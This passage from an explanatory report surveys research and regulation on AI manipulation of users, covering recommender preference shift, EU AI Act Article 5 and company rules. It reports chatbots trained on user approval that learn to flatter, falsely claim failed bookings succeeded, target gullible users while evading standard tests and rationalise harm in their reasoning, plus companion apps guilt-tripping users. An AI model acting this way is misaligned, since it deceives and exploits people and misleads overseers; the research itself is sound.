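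This suggests that the heaviest users may be the least responsive to likes from day to day. People who post out of habit may have formed the habit because of likes, but Turner and colleagues could not observe how the habits began. The likes in their data came from other users, who were presumably not trying to get anyone to post more.

Young people may be more responsive to likes than adults. In *Youths' sensitivity to social media feedback*, da Silva Pinho, Céspedes Izquierdo and colleagues (2024) fitted a similar model to the posts of 16,613 Instagram users. They estimated that adolescents adjusted their posting to likes at a rate 44% higher than adults. The difference was only 0.08 SD, so the two groups overlapped almost completely.

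Da Silva Pinho and colleagues then ran an experiment with 194 people on an imitation social network where they controlled the likes. When the number of likes dropped, adolescents' moods worsened more than adults' did, but the researchers found no corresponding change in how quickly people posted. The session lasted only 14 minutes, which may be too short for posting habits to change. Still, the experiment provides better evidence that likes affect how people feel than that they control how often people post.

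### An algorithm that controls the rewards

Unlike these studies, *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) involved a system that handed out rewards to get a particular behaviour. In the main experiment, people repeatedly chose between two squares on a screen. After each choice they saw either a smiling face, worth one cent, or a sad face. Before each choice, an algorithm that the researchers called the adversary set which squares would pay. It was designed to get people to choose one particular square as often as possible.

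The adversary could not reward that square every time, because it had to place exactly 25 rewards on each square over the whole task. A reward was lost if the person chose the other square. The researchers first trained a small neural network on data from 484 earlier participants to predict people's choices. They then trained the adversary against this network until it had learned which sequences of rewards worked.

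When 157 new participants played against the adversary, they chose the target square 70% of the time, although both squares had the same number of rewards to give. Simulations showed how it did this:

- It rewarded the target square generously at the start, until the person favoured it.
- It then rewarded that square only now and then, which kept the person choosing it while saving rewards for later.
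- It placed the other square's rewards on rounds when the person was unlikely to choose that square, so that most of them went unseen.

The adversary thus learned to use intermittent rewards by trial and error. It also adapted to how people learn. An adversary trained against a standard learning algorithm instead of human data achieved only 58% against the simulated humans.

The method also worked in a game of trust. In each of ten rounds, a person could invest up to 20 units with the adversary. The investment tripled, and the adversary decided how much to return. When the researchers trained it to maximise its own earnings, it returned a lot at first to build trust and then sharply less. When they trained it to equalise final earnings, it returned more and people invested more. The same technique can therefore benefit people or exploit them, depending on the goal its designers choose.

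This is the clearest evidence that an algorithm can condition people, because the researchers controlled the rewards and the algorithm learned to use them to produce a chosen behaviour. But the participants had no other reason to prefer either square. Someone deciding whether to report a colleague has many reasons, and a chatbot controls few of the rewards that matter to them. A company could probably improve a similar algorithm's predictions by training it on millions of people's histories, but real choices should still be harder to steer than the choice between two squares.

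### How changing the user can pay off

Dezfouli and colleagues explicitly designed their algorithm to steer people, but a recommender designed only to get clicks may also steer them. The earlier causal influence diagram showed that a long-term system, which maximises the sum of its rewards over many steps, can gain by changing the user, while a short-sighted system, which maximises only the next reward, cannot.

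Take an invented example. A user clicks on 50% of varied items. Narrow items, all on one theme, get clicks only 40% of the time at first, but each one has a 20% chance of turning the user into someone who clicks on 80% of them. If the system shows only narrow items, the chance that the user is still unchanged at item *t* is 0.8ᵗ⁻¹, so the expected number of clicks on that item is:

0.8 − 0.4 × 0.8ᵗ⁻¹

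| Item | Chance that the user has already changed | Expected clicks on this item if narrow | Total so far, narrow | Total so far, varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 20% | 0.48 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 36% | 0.54 | 1.42 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 49% | 0.60 | 2.02 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 87% | 0.75 | 6.21 | 5.00 |

Narrow items get fewer clicks on the first step but are ahead by the fourth, and after ten they have received about 6.2 clicks against 5. A system that maximises clicks over ten steps will therefore choose them. It needs only a record of which sequences of items led to more clicks, not a concept of preference or manipulation. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about addiction in their paper on characterising manipulation, noting that a recommender can't addict anyone in a single step but might over many.

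A short-sighted system would start with varied items, but it could still change its users by accident. Suppose it shows one narrow item in every ten to check whether people like narrow items. Each item then has a 2% chance of changing a user who has not yet changed, and after 100 items about 87% of users will have changed. Narrow items will now get more clicks, so the system will switch to them.

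The numbers do not show whether the change is bad. Clicks could follow the same pattern whether a news feed narrows someone's interests to a single grievance or a music service teaches its listeners to enjoy opera.

The example also assumes that recommendations can change what people like, which has some laboratory support. *Inferring trust in recommendation systems* (2025) reports an experiment in which a system told people whether they would like a piece of music before they heard it. These predictions shifted people's ratings, especially when they trusted the system. This was an immediate effect on ratings of individual pieces, which is much less than a lasting change of taste.

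Evidence from a real platform is harder to interpret. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a large randomised experiment on a temporary campaign meant to promote social good. The campaign changed what users did, and the recommender learned from their behaviour and kept showing them different content after the campaign ended. This made the platform more engaging, which nobody had intended. The experiment shows that a recommender can turn a brief change in behaviour into a lasting change in what people see, but the campaign may have revealed interests that users already had rather than changed their preferences.

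### Incentives that short-sighted training hides

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows that training a system to optimise only for the next click can fail to prevent it from conditioning users, because such training can hide the incentive to do so without removing it. "Auto-induced distributional shift" means that a system changes the data it will later receive, for example by changing its users. The incentive to cause this shift is hidden if the system would not learn to act on it, even though doing so would improve its results.

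A change in the training procedure can then reveal it. Krueger and colleagues used population-based training, which trains many copies of a system side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Although each copy may be short-sighted, this selection favours copies whose behaviour improves their later results. In the example above, copies that happened to show more narrow items would eventually have users who click more, so the procedure would keep and duplicate those copies.

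Krueger and colleagues first tested this in a simple game in which a program plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the program's score by half a point in the current round but raises it by a full point in the next. A program that maximises only its current score should never cooperate, and with ordinary training the programs almost never learned to cooperate. With population-based training they often did, particularly when there were many copies.

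They then simulated a news recommender whose goal was to predict which article a user would click on. It could become more accurate by predicting better, or by changing its audience so that prediction became easier. The simulation assumed that seeing an article increases interest in its topic, and that users drift away if the top article doesn't interest them. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate sooner, but also changed users' interests faster and further. At the same level of accuracy, it changed interests more than ordinary training did only when accuracy was above 60%, so weak recommenders may not be able to exploit the incentive to change their audience.

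The simulated users changed because the researchers built them to, so the experiment is not evidence about how much real users change. It does show that engineers can strengthen a system's influence on users without altering its stated goal. Something similar could happen when a company runs several versions of a feed for a month and keeps the one with the most engagement, even if every version is optimized only for the next click.

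Krueger and colleagues tried to solve the problem by moving the copies between groups of users, so that no copy would benefit from the changes it had caused. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

### Estimating and penalising preference shift

Another approach is to measure a recommender's influence before releasing it. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose training a model on records of what users saw and chose, to estimate how their preferences change in response to what they see. Engineers can then use the model to simulate how the same users' preferences would change under a new recommender.

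Carroll and colleagues also need a standard for deciding which changes are worrying. They choose reference points that seem fairly safe and flag large departures from them, without trying to define good changes. One reference point is the user's original preferences. Another is the preferences the user would have developed after seeing random items, which is meant to approximate having no recommender. For each item that a user chooses, they ask how much the user would have valued it with the original preferences and with these "natural" ones. The recommender's new goal is to maximise the sum of these two values and ordinary engagement.

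In the invented example, suppose that users' preferences would not have changed without the recommender. Ten narrow items get 6.2 clicks from users as the recommender changes them, but would have got only 4 under their original preferences. The score adds the clicks under the users' changed, original and natural preferences, so narrow items score 6.2 + 4 + 4 = 14.2. Varied items score 5 + 5 + 5 = 15, so the recommender now chooses them.

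Carroll and colleagues tested their method on simulated users, with these results:

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by original preferences | Value by natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with the new goal | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The ordinary long-term recommender got the most engagement, but it pushed most users towards one narrow range of preferences. Users would have seen no value in their choices by the standards they started with. The short-sighted recommender pushed them the same way, though less strongly. The new goal largely prevented this, but engagement was 30% lower than with the ordinary long-term recommender and about 8% lower than with the short-sighted one. Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight, but a company that sells advertising would be unlikely to see a 30% drop that way.

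In practice, engineers would have to estimate preferences from choices. When Carroll and colleagues did this, they overrated the manipulative recommender but still ranked it below the one with the new goal. However, they had designed the simulation so that changing users would be an effective strategy, and real preferences are more complicated. The method also penalises harmless changes. A music service that taught people to enjoy opera would score badly by their original tastes, and perhaps also by the tastes they would have developed from random items.

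### Chatbots trained on users' approval

Chatbot companies can collect free feedback through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The ratings reflect what users like, but users may like flattery or fail to notice a lie. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a model learns from such ratings. They started with a small open model from Meta that already had safety training. The model talked to users simulated by language models, and these simulated users rated it. The researchers then trained the model on the ratings and repeated the cycle.

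They tried four kinds of conversation:

- Some users described a harmful desire, such as taking drugs, and gave high ratings for encouragement. The model learned to encourage them.
- Others asked for help with a booking, which always failed because of an error they could not see. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded.
- Others were unsure whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. In the simulation, users who went ahead enjoyed it and then rated the chatbot more highly. The model learned to leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead.
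- Others asked political questions that revealed their opinions. The model learned to agree strongly, even with extreme views.

Unsurprisingly, a model learns to please users who all reward bad behaviour. In the more important experiment, only 2% of users in the first kind of conversation were easy to exploit in this way. The other 98% would have given the model bad ratings for encouraging their harmful desires, so it learned to recognise the susceptible users from details about their character, encouraged only them, and gave everyone else sensible advice. The researchers had described the susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result held when they used other cues.

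This combines classification with the search for reward. The model sorted users by their weaknesses because doing so produced better ratings, though nobody told it to. Whether unintended behaviour like this counts as manipulation depends on the definition. A company would also find it hard to notice, because the average user's experience would be fine. Williams and colleagues found that standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change, and when only 2% of users were susceptible, the scores were the same as before training.

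Obvious remedies worked only partly. Adding safety examples improved the model's scores on the standard tests but made little difference to the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more. In the booking conversations, however, this filtering stopped the model from lying but led it to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

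When the researchers let the model write out its reasoning before answering, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. They suggest that training had taught it to find excuses for whatever earned high ratings. Its reasoning could therefore mislead a company that read it to check for bad motives.

In these experiments, the model learned from rewards but the simulated users did not learn. The results therefore show that approval can teach a model to flatter, deceive and exploit, but not that the model can condition people. Williams and colleagues also admit that some of the simulated ratings were unrealistic, especially in the conversations about trying something harmful. Their best reply is that only a few real users need to give such ratings for a model to learn to target them.

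### Sycophancy in a real product

Training on users' approval contributed to the sycophancy of an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI released in April 2025. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because it flattered users excessively and agreed with obviously bad ideas. The company explained that a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together with other changes, had weakened the reward that had limited sycophancy. In tests before the release, users had seemed to like the new version, although some expert testers felt that something was off.

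The episode confirms part of what Williams and colleagues found in simulation, since a product used by hundreds of millions of people became more sycophantic after training on their approval. It does not show that the model singled out vulnerable users. It also does not show conditioning, because the update was too brief to reveal whether flattery changed how often people used ChatGPT.

According to Akbulut and colleagues' summary, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that models give more sycophantic advice than people do, and that such advice can make users less inclined to act considerately in a conflict. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people who discussed a real dispute with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also trusted the model more and said they were more likely to use it again.

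These findings provide evidence for both halves of a possible loop, in which flattery makes users want to return and their approval trains the model to flatter. But people who say they would return may not actually return more often. The experiments show that people like flattery and that it can change their judgement of a dispute, which is a harm in its own right. Showing that it conditions them would require evidence that it changed their behaviour over time.

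Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues come closer to this, finding, according to Akbulut and colleagues, that repeated exposure to sycophantic advice could leave people less satisfied with their interactions with other people. The users' preferences may have shifted towards reassurance, like those of the imagined office worker, and this could make them easier to please.

### Companion apps and the long goodbye

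Companion apps offer chatbots that act as a friend or romantic partner, and their makers usually earn more when people stay longer. In 2025, Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School found that when users of popular companion apps said goodbye, the chatbot used an emotional tactic to keep them there in more than a third of cases. It might make the user feel guilty for leaving, hint at something interesting they were about to miss, or act as if the user needed its permission to leave.

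The researchers then tested such replies in controlled conversations with American adults. The replies made people stay longer and send more messages after saying goodbye. In the most effective case, people sent more than ten times as many messages. They stayed mainly because they were curious or because they were annoyed and wanted to answer back, not because they were enjoying themselves. This is good evidence of manipulation on Klenk's or Noggle's account, since the chatbot pressured people to stay without giving them a good reason.

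The study is weaker evidence of conditioning. Keeping someone in a conversation for another few minutes does not teach them to come back tomorrow. A guilt trip after every goodbye might eventually discourage people from saying goodbye, but they could respond by closing the app without a word. The tactics also made people more inclined to stop using the app, which may reduce use in the long run. The study did not establish where the tactics came from. The apps may have learned them from users' reactions, but developers could have written them into the instructions, or the models could have copied them from human writing.

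Users' attachment to these apps may be a better reason for concern than any single tactic. Akbulut and colleagues describe a long trial by Hannah Kirk and colleagues in which chatbots that sought a relationship with the user had some effect on attachment. Giving the chatbot access to earlier conversations made people more likely to see it as a friend, but did not affect how appealing they found it or their emotional health. Attachment does not show conditioning by itself, because people can become attached to someone who is good for them, but it does make a chatbot's approval or disappointment a stronger reward or punishment.

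Similarly, the office worker may have returned the next evening for the praise or because the advice was useful. To find out, a company could randomly vary how much praise users receive while keeping the advice the same. If users who received more praise came back more often, and continued to after the praise stopped and the advice got worse, the company would have good evidence that it had conditioned them.

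## What laws and company rules prohibit

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulation by AI since February 2025. The ban applies to providers, who put AI systems on the market, and deployers, who use them professionally, such as an employer that gives its staff a chatbot. A company that breaks it risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Systems built only for scientific research are exempt, so researchers can still study the banned techniques.

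The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explains the ban most fully, going through each clause with examples. According to the Commission's announcement, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), the guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority over how the ban is interpreted.

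### Manipulative and deceptive techniques

Clause (a) applies only if four conditions hold together:

- Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- These techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and lead to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
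- The result causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The original proposal for the EU AI Act covered only subliminal techniques, such as images that flash past too quickly to notice. Amendments from the European Parliament added manipulative and deceptive techniques, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

The European Commission largely agrees with the critics of the hiddenness and intention tests. The clause can protect people who know about an influence but cannot resist it, so telling people about a technique does not automatically make it legal. The clause can also apply to a system that learned to manipulate without anyone intending it to. The Commission cites Carroll and colleagues' paper on characterising manipulation to support this point.

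There is an exception for manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental", if the provider has taken suitable precautions against significant harm. A company that trained a chatbot on users' approval might argue that the resulting flattery was incidental. That argument would be weaker if the company's own testers had warned that something seemed wrong, as some of OpenAI's did before it released the sycophantic update to GPT-4o.

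An authority only has to show that a technique was likely to change someone's behaviour, not that it did. Authorities usually consider the effect on an average member of the targeted group, but they can consider a specific individual when the manipulation is personalised. The Commission draws here on consumer law, under which even accurate information can mislead if a seller presents it in a way that distorts the buyer's decision. The Commission also holds that people must know the available options to make an informed decision, so leaving one out could count as impairing the decision.

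The clause probably does not apply to a changed opinion alone. Interfering with how people form beliefs can be part of the impairment, but the clause also requires an effect on what they decide or do.

### When harm is significant

The harm may be physical, psychological or financial, and it may fall on someone other than the user. The European Commission considers how severe the harm is, how long it lasts, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Bruises and temporary discomfort will usually not qualify.

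In two of its examples, legality depends on this condition. In one, a well-being chatbot exploits users' weaknesses and pushes them into exercising without rest or water, and someone has a heart attack. This is illegal even if the provider didn't intend the harm, unless the provider took proper precautions. In the other, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, which is legal because the benefit to their health outweighs some passing discomfort. Susser and colleagues would still object to the second chatbot if it influenced people covertly, because they think even helpful manipulation wrongs the person.

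The Commission's example of an illegal companion app is one that makes users emotionally dependent and may contribute to suicidal behaviour. A companion app that uses a humanlike manner to keep people engaged is legal if it is unlikely to cause unhealthy dependence or other serious harm. The apps that made users feel guilty for saying goodbye would therefore probably be legal, unless a regulator could show an effect more serious than keeping irritated users chatting for a few extra minutes.

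The number of people affected helps determine whether harm is significant, but the Commission also holds that the effects on individuals must be material and significant in every case. On this reading, trivial harms to many people do not together count as significant harm.

### Exploiting vulnerable people

Clause (b) covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also requires that the system materially distort behaviour and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Unlike clause (a), it does not require that the system impair the ability to make an informed decision, because the people it protects may already be less able to make one.

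Some of the European Commission's examples closely resemble conditioning. An AI toy gives children digital rewards and praise for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture. A game studies each child's behaviour and gives personalised rewards at unpredictable times to encourage compulsive play. Both are illegal because they are likely to seriously harm children, but ordinary games and learning apps remain legal.

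The list of vulnerabilities is short. Extreme poverty, debt, temporary unemployment and migration status can count as a specific situation. Loneliness does not, because anyone can be lonely, and neither does gullibility. In Williams and colleagues' simulations, the chatbot learned to pick out users who were gullible or dependent on it. That behaviour would generally fall under clause (a) instead.

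### Scoring people and inferring their beliefs

Clause (c) bans some kinds of social scoring. It applies when a system evaluates or classifies people over a period of time, using their social behaviour or their known, inferred or predicted characteristics, and the score leads to worse treatment. That treatment must also occur in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, be unjustified or out of proportion to what the person did, or both.

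The clause does not require significant harm, and singling someone out for an extra inspection can be enough. In one of the European Commission's examples, a municipality scores residents' trustworthiness and withdraws benefits from those who return library books late or do too little volunteering. The clause also binds private companies, such as an insurer that sets life insurance premiums using unrelated spending data from a bank. Credit scores based on relevant financial data remain legal, and so does most targeted advertising.

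Clause (g) bans systems that categorise individuals from biometric data, such as their faces or voices, to infer certain sensitive traits, including political opinions, trade union membership, and religious or philosophical beliefs. The ban applies even if no harm results. For example, a platform may not infer users' politics from their faces in uploaded photos to send them political messages.

But the Commission excludes social media activity from biometric categorisation, so the clause would not stop a company from inferring users' politics from their Reddit comments, as Lee and colleagues did, though data protection law might. Biometric data can include how someone types but not the opinions they type, which means the clause does not cover most of the moral classification that a chatbot could do.

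A neighbouring clause bans inferring emotions from biometric data at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. For example, a company could not normally give its staff an assistant that measured their anxiety from physical signs of stress.

### Article 5 and the office worker

Suppose the employer secretly instructed the chatbot to discourage reports, and the worker kept quiet about the false expenses. The chatbot probably used a manipulative technique, and hiding the reporting line at the end may have impaired the worker's decision. But it is hard to see who suffered significant harm. The ban therefore probably does not apply, although it could if a few facts were different.

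| Clause | Why the original case probably falls outside | A change that could bring it inside |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Manipulation | No significant harm | The colleague is hiding a safety fault that could injure people |
| (b) Vulnerability | Valuing loyalty is not a listed vulnerability | The chatbot exploits the worker's insecure migration status, and serious harm is likely |
| (c) Social scoring | The profile only shapes the chatbot's answers | The employer uses the profile to refuse the worker a promotion |
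| (g) Biometric categorisation | The chatbot works from text | The chatbot infers the worker's religious beliefs from their face |

The change to clause (c) is the most realistic. The chatbot collected its evidence over months, partly from a story about a friend, and a promotion is unrelated to any of that. The employer would more easily break the law by acting on the profile than by using it to slant advice, even though the advice is what manipulates the worker.

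Clause (a) could apply even if nobody intended the slant, because an effect is enough. The provider would then argue that the slant was incidental and that it had taken precautions.

### The 2026 amendment and enforcement

The EU amended Article 5 in July 2026 without changing these clauses. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The bans took effect on 2 December (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

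The same amendment changed who enforces the Act. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, is now solely responsible for supervising most chatbots whose provider also built the underlying model, and AI systems within the largest online platforms. Its responsibility covers the providers of these systems, but not other companies that use them. If an employer secretly instructed such a chatbot, the AI Office would deal with the chatbot's provider, and a national authority would deal with the employer.

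The manipulation clauses seem largely untested. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (October 2026) described a matter involving OpenAI and Anthropic as the first test of enforcement. That matter concerned incidents at AI laboratories rather than manipulation of users.

### The code of practice for general-purpose models

Article 5 covers AI systems and how people use them. Separate rules cover the general-purpose models that those systems are built on, and providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. For the most capable models, harmful manipulation is one of four risks that providers must assess under the code, along with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control over AI. Providers that sign the code commit to testing for these risks, deciding in advance what level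 is acceptable, and adding safeguards where needed.

The code describes manipulation as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. Unlike Article 5, it includes distorted beliefs, but it would be unlikely to cover a single employer's slanted chatbot.

The European Commission can now enforce the rules behind the code. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their availability and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

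### Rules in the United States and China

American states have mostly regulated companion chatbots, focusing on disclosure and suicide prevention. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If operators know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user every three hours to take a break. New York requires operators to regularly remind users of all ages that the companion is not human.

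An early version of the Californian bill would also have required operators to take reasonable steps to prevent chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, which would have addressed conditioning directly. Legislators removed this requirement before the bill passed. The disclosures that remain may correct a user's false belief that they are talking to a person, but someone can know that a companion is software and still find it hard to stop talking to it.

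Texas has a law closer to Article 5, also in force since January 2026. It bans developing or deploying AI with intent to incite self-harm, violence or crime, and bars government bodies from social scoring. It is much narrower than the EU's ban because it doesn't cover unintended manipulation or social scoring by private companies.

China regulates the design of recommender systems directly. Under rules in force since 2022, companies may not use algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. They must also let users turn off personalised recommendations and delete the tags that describe them. In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personality and form emotional bonds with users. The draft banned emotional manipulation by these services and prohibited companies from designing them to create dependence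 or replace human contact. It also required a reminder after two hours of continuous use.

### Company rules

Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks for their most advanced models in 2025, and that most such measures are voluntary. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic approach manipulation differently.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a capability threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The threshold covers models that could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings and so cause severe harm. If a model reaches it, the company commits to reviewing whether its safeguards are adequate before release. The threshold concerns what a model could do if misused, so a model could regularly flatter or pressure users in minor ways without reaching it.

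OpenAI once had a similar threshold. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion as a potentially catastrophic risk, but the company dropped the category in April 2025. It said it would instead deal with persuasion through its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, and by restricting political campaigning and investigating misuse. The Model Spec forbids a model to steer users towards "an agenda of its own", and counts selective emphasis and leaving out viewpoints as ways of steering. That description fits the office worker's answer, but an employer's secret instruction is not the model's own agenda, so that case would depend on OpenAI's other rules.

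The most direct rule against manipulation is in Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026 to describe the character and conduct the company wants from Claude. Claude should not exploit psychological weaknesses or otherwise "bypass someone's rational agency", and may appeal to emotions only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. If Claude is reluctant to disclose how it is influencing someone, that is a warning sign of manipulation. Operators can restrict what Claude does for users, but may not turn it against users' interests. An instruction to talk workers out of reporting misconduct would probably break this rule if staying silent was bad for the workers. It is less clear what Claude should do if only the employer would benefit from a report.

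These company rules cover more than Article 5 does, but users have little recourse when a company breaks them. Models may also fail to follow the rules. In Costello and colleagues' last experiment, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 argued effectively for conspiracy theories when researchers told it to.

### Should a ban require harm or condemn the method?

Akbulut and colleagues point out that Article 5 and the code of practice define harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. They argue that tests should also cover process harm, the wrong done by how a system influences people. Their argument is about evaluating models before release, but one could also ask whether the law should address process harm.

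There are good reasons for a ban on manipulation to require harm. Almost everyone tries to influence other people, and definitions of manipulation differ on which attempts count. Klenk's definition covers even a cafeteria manager who puts fruit at eye level. A ban that didn't require harm could expose such a manager to a fine, or discourage companies from giving emotional but sensible health advice. The European Commission also says the prohibitions in Article 5 of the AI Act should be read narrowly, because violations of them interfere the most with other people's freedoms and bring the Act's highest fines.

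Some of the reasons for condemning the method are practical. Akbulut and colleagues note that before a model's release, testers can observe how it behaves but not what will happen to its users. Small harms to individuals may also add up to a large harm to society. If a slanted chatbot swayed 1% of voters, no single voter would have suffered much, so clause (a) would probably not apply even if the slant changed the result of an election. Some harm is also hard to trace. If the office worker keeps quiet, nobody may ever find out what harm resulted.

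However, Akbulut and colleagues' own results weaken one argument for focusing on method. They had hoped that how often a model used manipulative tactics would predict how much it influenced people, but it did not do so consistently. Counting such tactics is therefore a poor substitute for measuring harm. It could still be right to ban them, just as the law punishes attempted fraud, but the justification would have to be that the attempt itself wrongs people.

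EU law already bans some methods without requiring significant harm. Consumer law bans misleading and aggressive sales practices that are likely to change a purchase, and another law prohibits online platforms from designing their interfaces to deceive or manipulate users. Neither would clearly protect a worker who asks an employer's chatbot for moral advice. The new ban on sexual images offers another approach that does not require proof of significant harm in each case. A provider whose system was not built to make such images breaks the law only if the system could foreseeably and repeatedly produce them and lacks adequate safeguards.

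Manipulation is harder to define than a sexual image, so a general ban on manipulative methods would be risky. A narrower rule seems more defensible. It could forbid operators from presenting a chatbot as neutral while secretly instructing it to steer users, and carry smaller fines than those for serious harm. In the office worker's case, an inspector could establish a breach by reading the system prompt, without working out what the worker would otherwise have done. The rule would not cover a slant that emerged from training, because there would be no instruction to find. Addressing such a slant would still require evidence of how the chatbot behaves across many conversations.

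## Can manipulation be measured, detected and resisted?

Researchers can test a chatbot for manipulation by examining what it writes or by measuring its effects on users. Google DeepMind did both in a 2026 evaluation and found that a chatbot that used more manipulative tactics did not reliably change more minds.

### Google DeepMind's evaluation

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, using Google's model Gemini 3 Pro. In each study, about a third of the participants read one-sided information cards. The rest talked to the model, which had a hidden goal of steering them towards one option. For half of these people, the researchers used the system prompt to instruct the model to use specific manipulative tactics. For the other half, they gave it only the goal, along with an instruction not to deceive anyone or make up information.

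| Subject | Decision | Commitment in principle | Commitment of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Support or oppose a national policy | Sign a petition | Donate part of a bonus to a campaign group |
| Finance | Divide an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one | Talk to a financial adviser | Stake a bonus on the chosen strategy |
| Health | Choose between a stronger food supplement and one with fewer risks | Talk to a health adviser | Give up part of a bonus for a trial supply |

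The researchers had invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements, and they explained this to participants afterwards.

The model was most effective in finance. People who talked to it were more likely than those who read cards to move towards the fund it promoted and to stake their bonus. On policy, they were more likely to move towards the position it promoted and to sign a petition, but not detectably more likely to donate.

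The health results were weaker. The model instructed to use tactics changed more people's preferences than the cards did, but the model given only a goal was worse than the cards at strengthening existing preferences. Neither version clearly affected what people committed to. These results don't show that people are hard to manipulate about their health, because the health cards were written as reviews from other users and were unusually persuasive, which made them harder to beat. Participants also found the model more repetitive on this subject, perhaps because its safety training made it stick closely to its instructions.

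Results in India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. For example, Indian participants were more likely to make commitments about policy and health, although their beliefs strengthened less. A test that measured only opinions would have missed the difference in commitments. But the comparisons between countries did not subtract the effect of the cards in each country, so the differences may partly reflect how readily people in each country sign petitions or give up a bonus.

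### Do manipulative tactics predict success?

Akbulut and colleagues used another language model to search the policy conversations for eight tactics: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning other groups, making people doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of the model's replies when it was told to use them, and in 8.8% when it had only a hidden goal and no instruction to manipulate.

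However, the two versions did not differ detectably in how many people they swayed on policy, although one used manipulative tactics more than three times as often. People changed their minds less in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more in those where it maligned other groups or made people doubt their surroundings. These are only correlations, and the researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons. The model may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting, so the results do not show that such appeals backfire.

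The counts are also uncertain. The judge classified 94.8% of clear-cut examples correctly, but its verdicts matched people's on only 57.3% of a harder set. That set contained unusually many borderline cases because it consisted of replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, but a careful manipulator would probably write borderline replies too.

Counting tactics also misses manipulation that uses none of the eight. The office worker's chatbot put loyalty first and the reporting line last, without threats, false promises or appeals to guilt. A judge looking for the eight tactics would probably not flag its answer.

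### Agents with hidden objectives

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, also found that an AI agent with a hidden goal could manipulate people without being given a list of tactics. They gave 233 people imaginary decisions about what to buy or how to handle an emotional problem. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, such as buying an unnecessarily expensive product or blaming oneself for a conflict. People rated the options, talked to one of three AI agents, and rated them again. One agent tried to help, another had a hidden goal of promoting a harmful option, and the third had the same kind of goal plus a list of psychological tactics.

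| Outcome | Helpful agent | Hidden objective | Hidden objective and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to a harmful option, finance | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Switched to a harmful option, emotional | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Switched to the best option, finance | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Switched to the best option, emotional | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |
| Found the agent helpful, finance | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
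| Mentioned signs of a hidden motive, finance | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for harmful switches in finance (35.8% with the helpful agent and 62.3% with the agent that had a hidden objective), but the gap is large in both sets of figures.

Giving the chatbot a list of tactics did not lead more people to choose harmful options, but more people noticed that something was wrong. An operator who gives a chatbot only a goal may therefore be harder to catch than one who also tells it how to manipulate people. The researchers did not ask participants directly whether they suspected a hidden motive, so others may have had suspicions they did not mention.

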